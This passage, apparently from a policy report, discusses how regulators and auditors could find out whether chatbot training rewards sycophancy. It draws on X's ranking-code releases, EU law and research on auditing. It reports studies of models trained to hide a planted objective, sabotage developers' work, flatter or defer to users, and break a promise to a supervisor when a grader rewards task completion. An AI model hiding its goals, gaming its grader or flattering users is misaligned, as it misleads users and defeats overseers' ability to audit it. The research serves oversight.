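| Safeguards do not reduce repetition enough | Reminders to take a break do not change the conversation | A/B tests, including those of safeguards that the company rejected |

The Commission's proposed remedy, that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, transfers less well to chatbots. A thumbs-up is an explicit preference, and OpenAI believes that rewarding it helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A regulator should distinguish between a user's approval of one answer and a standing instruction such as "tell me when I'm wrong". A company that gave more weight to the instruction would respect what the user asked for without rewarding every pleasant reply.

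Logs could show how often conversations escalate, but not whether training was responsible, because some users would escalate with any listener. To test the effect of training, the company could have two versions of the chatbot, one trained with the approval signal and one without, continue the same conversations from the third turn with the same simulated user. If conversations escalated more with the version trained on the signal, the signal would be a likely cause.

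Internal documents could then show whether the company noticed the escalation and kept the signal because usage rose. Without the experiment, they would be poor evidence. For example, a memo that made return visits a launch criterion would prove that managers wanted users to come back, but not that this goal made the chatbot flatter them.

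## Inspecting the code, the model and its training

To find out whether a reward made a chatbot flatter people, a company can train one version with the reward and one without. An outside auditor would need the model, the reward and the training data to run that comparison or check the company's own. Auditors of feeds have little experience with this kind of access. The best-known case is X, which voluntarily published part of its ranking system.

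### What outsiders learned from X's code

In March 2023, Twitter released the code that ranked posts and, separately, the weight of each kind of engagement. It withheld the trained neural networks that predicted engagement, along with their training data. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that outsiders therefore couldn't run the system to learn why a particular post reached a particular person, or why some kinds of post spread further. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, although platforms increasingly use such classifiers to reduce a post's reach without telling anyone.

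On 20 January 2026, X published the code of a new system that ranks posts with a model based on Grok. Elon Musk had promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this time X withheld the weights "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, told Engadget that X had released the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. In May, X (2026) added a small trained model that anyone can run.

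| | 2023 release | 2026 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking code | Published | Published |
| Actions that the system predicts | Ten | 15 |
| Weight of each action | Published | Withheld |
| Trained ranking model | Withheld | A small version, since May |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld |

The scoring formula has the same form as before, but the list of actions now includes pausing over a post, which Narayanan had been glad to find missing in 2023. Without the weights, nobody outside X can tell how much a pause counts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases only seem to make an audit possible. His criticism is somewhat harsh on the 2023 release, which gave outsiders the most informative numbers in the system, but it fairly describes what the 2026 releases reveal about X's target.

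Narayanan also argued that data matters much more than code. Models trained on the same data with different algorithms tend to behave more alike than models trained with the same algorithm on different data. If this also holds for chatbots, publishing ChatGPT's training code would reveal very little about what OpenAI trained it to do.

### What an auditor could inspect in a chatbot

To reproduce someone's feed, an auditor needs that day's posts and the person's history, so a full inspection quickly intrudes on other people's privacy. A chatbot is more self-contained. An auditor with its parameter file, the system prompt and enough computing power can hold the same conversations users do. The company may also have kept earlier versions, the reward models and the training data. An auditor can use each of these to answer a different question about the optimization target.

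| Access | What the auditor could do | What it could reveal about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Ask questions and hold long conversations | Whether the chatbot flatters people, but not why |
| Control over the raw text that the model continues | Write the start of a reply, or have the model write the user's next message | Habits that training has suppressed in ordinary replies |
| Parameters | Measure and alter internal activity, or train a copy further | Whether activity linked to agreement or grading changes the answers |
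| Earlier versions | Run the same test after each stage of training | Which stage made the chatbot more flattering |
| Reward models and instructions to raters | Score answers that differ in whether they agree with the user | Whether training rewarded agreement |
| Training data | Search the example answers and ratings | What the chatbot learned to imitate |
| All of these and the launch records | Compare released with rejected versions, and question staff | Whether the company chose a version because it raised engagement |

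*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a system as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries yield concrete evidence about that system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than query access. The two positions are compatible, since query access can be necessary without being sufficient.

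### Four teams and a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether deeper access helps auditors find a hidden objective. They planted one in a language model and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

They planted it in three steps. First, they trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Next, they trained it to exploit 47 of these quirks. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when asked. The finished model also exploited the other five quirks, which the documents described but the training never rewarded. This suggests it acquired a general tendency to produce whatever the documents said reward models score highly, and not just 47 separate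 habits.

The three teams that received the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, where the documents about reward models were strong evidence. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and tried unusual prompts. One prompting technique has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can expose information the model was trained to leave out when it answers as the assistant.

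Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, because the fourth may have just been less lucky. The data also contained documents that came close to stating the answer, and a real company's data may contain nothing so explicit. The experiment is still unusually relevant to chatbots that flatter people, because the planted objective was a form of sycophancy directed at the reward model. Someone who could only chat with the model might have noticed the odd use of chocolate in its recipes, but to explain it they would have had to connect it with dozens of other oddities.

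### Automated auditors

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), AI agents played it many times with similar tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were again essential. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new problem.

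In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a different result from a wider test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, or steering conversations towards emotional attachment. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

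| The investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the start of many replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need the model's parameters, which weakens the case for demanding access to the parameters first. But these tools require control over the raw text that the model receives, which ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. *AuditBench* also did not test searching the training data, one of the methods that had worked best in the earlier game.

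The investigator reliably identified flattery and emotional bonding by chatting alone. It identified deference in only 17 of 64 attempts that way, compared with 41 when it also had records of longer test conversations. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. No tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. On models that had the same training against confessing but had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the investigator succeeded in 82.6% of attempts with the helper that has the model continue raw text.

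Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, prepared three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then read some of the worst-scoring ones and correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but its summaries left it out. An overseer who receives only a company's summary of an automated audit could miss such evidence.

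This was a fairly easy test, since the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The human auditor also does this job for Anthropic's real releases, so an outsider might have needed more time.

### Testing the reward model

An auditor can test a reward model without talking to the chatbot. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five publicly available reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They chose questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. Then they added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer and checked whether the reward model now scored the wrong answer above the correct one.

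| Reward model | Preferred the user's answer when it was wrong | Preferred the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest case of deference. It almost always preferred the right answer when the user suggested it, but switched to the user's wrong answer more than half the time. DeBERTa, an older model, did little better when the user was right than when the user was wrong, so its result may be partly due to unreliability.

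The team could reduce some other biases, such as a preference for long answers, by removing a single pattern from the reward model's internal activity. This did not work for sycophancy, because removing the pattern also made the reward model less likely to reward agreement with users who were right. The test covers only questions with a known answer. It is harder to measure whether a reward model gives higher scores to flattering advice about a marriage.

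A biased reward model does not affect every chatbot equally. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of training on rewards, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model gives each of those answers one point more than the others. With β at 1, the share of endorsing answers rises to about 40%, and with β at 2 to about 65%. If the chatbot had endorsed the belief in only 1% of its answers, the stronger push would raise the share to about 7%. An auditor therefore needs to test the earlier version of the chatbot as well as the reward model to estimate how much harm the reward could do.

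### When sycophancy appears in training

Earlier versions can also show that the reward was not the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Their results for one model, OLMo 3, show how the score changed from stage to stage.

| Test | After learning from text | After learning from example answers | After training on preferences | Final version |
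|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |

Training on preferences made only a small difference to OLMo 3. Across three models and three tests, this training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase late in training, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came after a final stage that rewarded answers that software could check, so anyone looking only at human ratings would have missed it.

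These results don't refute OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The open models are far smaller than GPT-4o, and their developers reported no training stage like OpenAI's, which used thumbs-up ratings from live users. Some of the example answers may also have come from other chatbots, whose training had rewarded agreement. But an overseer who asks OpenAI only about rewards based on users' reactions could miss a large source of flattery, so the request should also cover the example answers.

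### Whether the model follows its grader

A chatbot may give honest answers because its training made honesty a stable habit, or because graders have been rewarding honesty. The answers look the same until the graders start to reward something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to tell the two cases apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

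They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the automatic grader prefers one style of computer code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences in the prompt. The measure is:

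gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader is said to prefer it − how often it uses that style when users are said to prefer it

A large positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader. The team repeated the procedure with OpenAI's leadership in place of users. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party but was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

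They then tested four versions of o3, a reasoning model, from successive points in one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then complete a task that was hard to finish without it. In the documents for this test, the grader rewarded completed tasks, while OpenAI's leadership rewarded honesty.

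| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what the documents said about the grader. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and it doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

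The same design could test a chatbot for flattery. One copy would read that raters reward agreement while users want frank criticism, and the other would read the reverse. If one copy flattered more than the other, that would suggest that the chatbot's manner depends on what it reads about raters' preferences. Similar results from both copies would not rule out flattery, because training can also make it a habit that doesn't depend on any information about raters.

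Anthropic has looked for similar signs inside newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite its report on Claude Opus 4.8, which says that a monitor found internal activity associated with grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed such activity in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. An outsider would need the models' parameters to repeat either test.

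### Written specifications and actual behaviour

Companies also publish what they want their chatbots to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic has a similar document called Claude's constitution. Both discourage sycophancy, and the Model Spec already did so in April 2025, when OpenAI released its most notoriously sycophantic update.

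*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against such documents. One model wrote test questions for each rule (2,360 in all), the model under test answered them, and a third judged whether the answers followed the rule. Anthropic's models did best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on its own constitution. That model is now old, and it could have averaged 84% while usually breaking one of the rules.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test suite that OpenAI has since built for itself. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* calls for developers to report both how well their models follow the published document and what they do to ensure it. The second matters more for finding the target, because a good score doesn't show what the company rewarded.

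A reward model can contradict the document it is based on. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, choose between answers using Claude's constitution as its guide. They then fitted a reward model to those choices, with a separate weight for each quality of an answer. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was close to zero when Qwen, another open model, made the choices, and negative when OpenAI's GPT-OSS did. An auditor who read only the constitution would have been wrong about whether the first reward model encouraged sycophancy. The researchers could correct the weight because it was visible.

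### Objections to deeper access

Companies have good reason to protect a model's parameters. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a thief who copied the parameters could use the model without paying and remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal protections that would reduce this risk. An auditor could work at the company's offices, on computers disconnected from outside networks, and leave with only the results. This would protect well against theft, but the company could still limit the audit by providing too little computing power or time.

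Trade secrets are easier to protect if the company discloses material in stages. The auditor could begin by sending OpenAI 1,000 pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they agree with the user. OpenAI would score them with its reward model and return the results without revealing how the model works. If the answers that agreed with the user tended to score higher, the auditor could ask for the instructions to raters and the earlier versions, and inspect the parameters only if the cause was still unclear. To prevent OpenAI from substituting a reward model that favours agreement less, the auditor would need the original file's digital fingerprint that OpenAI had recorded during training.

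Planted objectives are probably easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that the narrow training they used may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges gradually. Auditors in these games also know that there may be a single answer to find, whereas a commercial chatbot's target is a mixture of many rewards and decisions. Success rates from the games are therefore a poor guide to how often a real audit would succeed. This matters less for detecting flattery, which auditors can usually observe directly, than for finding the reason behind it.

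Qualified auditors are scarce too. Anthropic found it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts even for a statistically meaningful auditing game. Automated agents can do much of the routine work, but in the sabotage test a person still had to read the transcripts. A regulator could make better use of the few experts by having them examine major changes in training instead of every release.

### What the law allows

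EU law provides some of this access, mainly to people whom the company or the Commission has chosen. Article 37 of the DSA entitles the auditor that OpenAI hires to all data relevant to the audit, which could include a reward model if OpenAI's duty to assess systemic risks covers such models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. But it can use these powers only if it has found the company's documents insufficient or is investigating a systemic risk.

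Neither law gives a university or campaign group a general right to inspect a model on its own initiative. Vetted researchers can request data under the DSA, but OpenAI could argue that parameters and reward models do not count as data under that law.

Feed oversight offers little precedent for using these powers. X chose what to publish, paid auditors mostly checked records and settings, and the Commission tested TikTok's feed without needing the exact algorithm. But for a chatbot, the reward models, training data and earlier versions are the most direct evidence of what the company trained it to do. Reward models are a sensible place to start, because testing them takes few resources and exposes no private conversations.

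A company might apply a target only when choosing which version to release. To look for such a target, an auditor would also need the rejected candidates. If OpenAI had repeatedly released the more flattering of two equally accurate candidates, the auditor would have good reason to ask which measure the company had used to choose between them.
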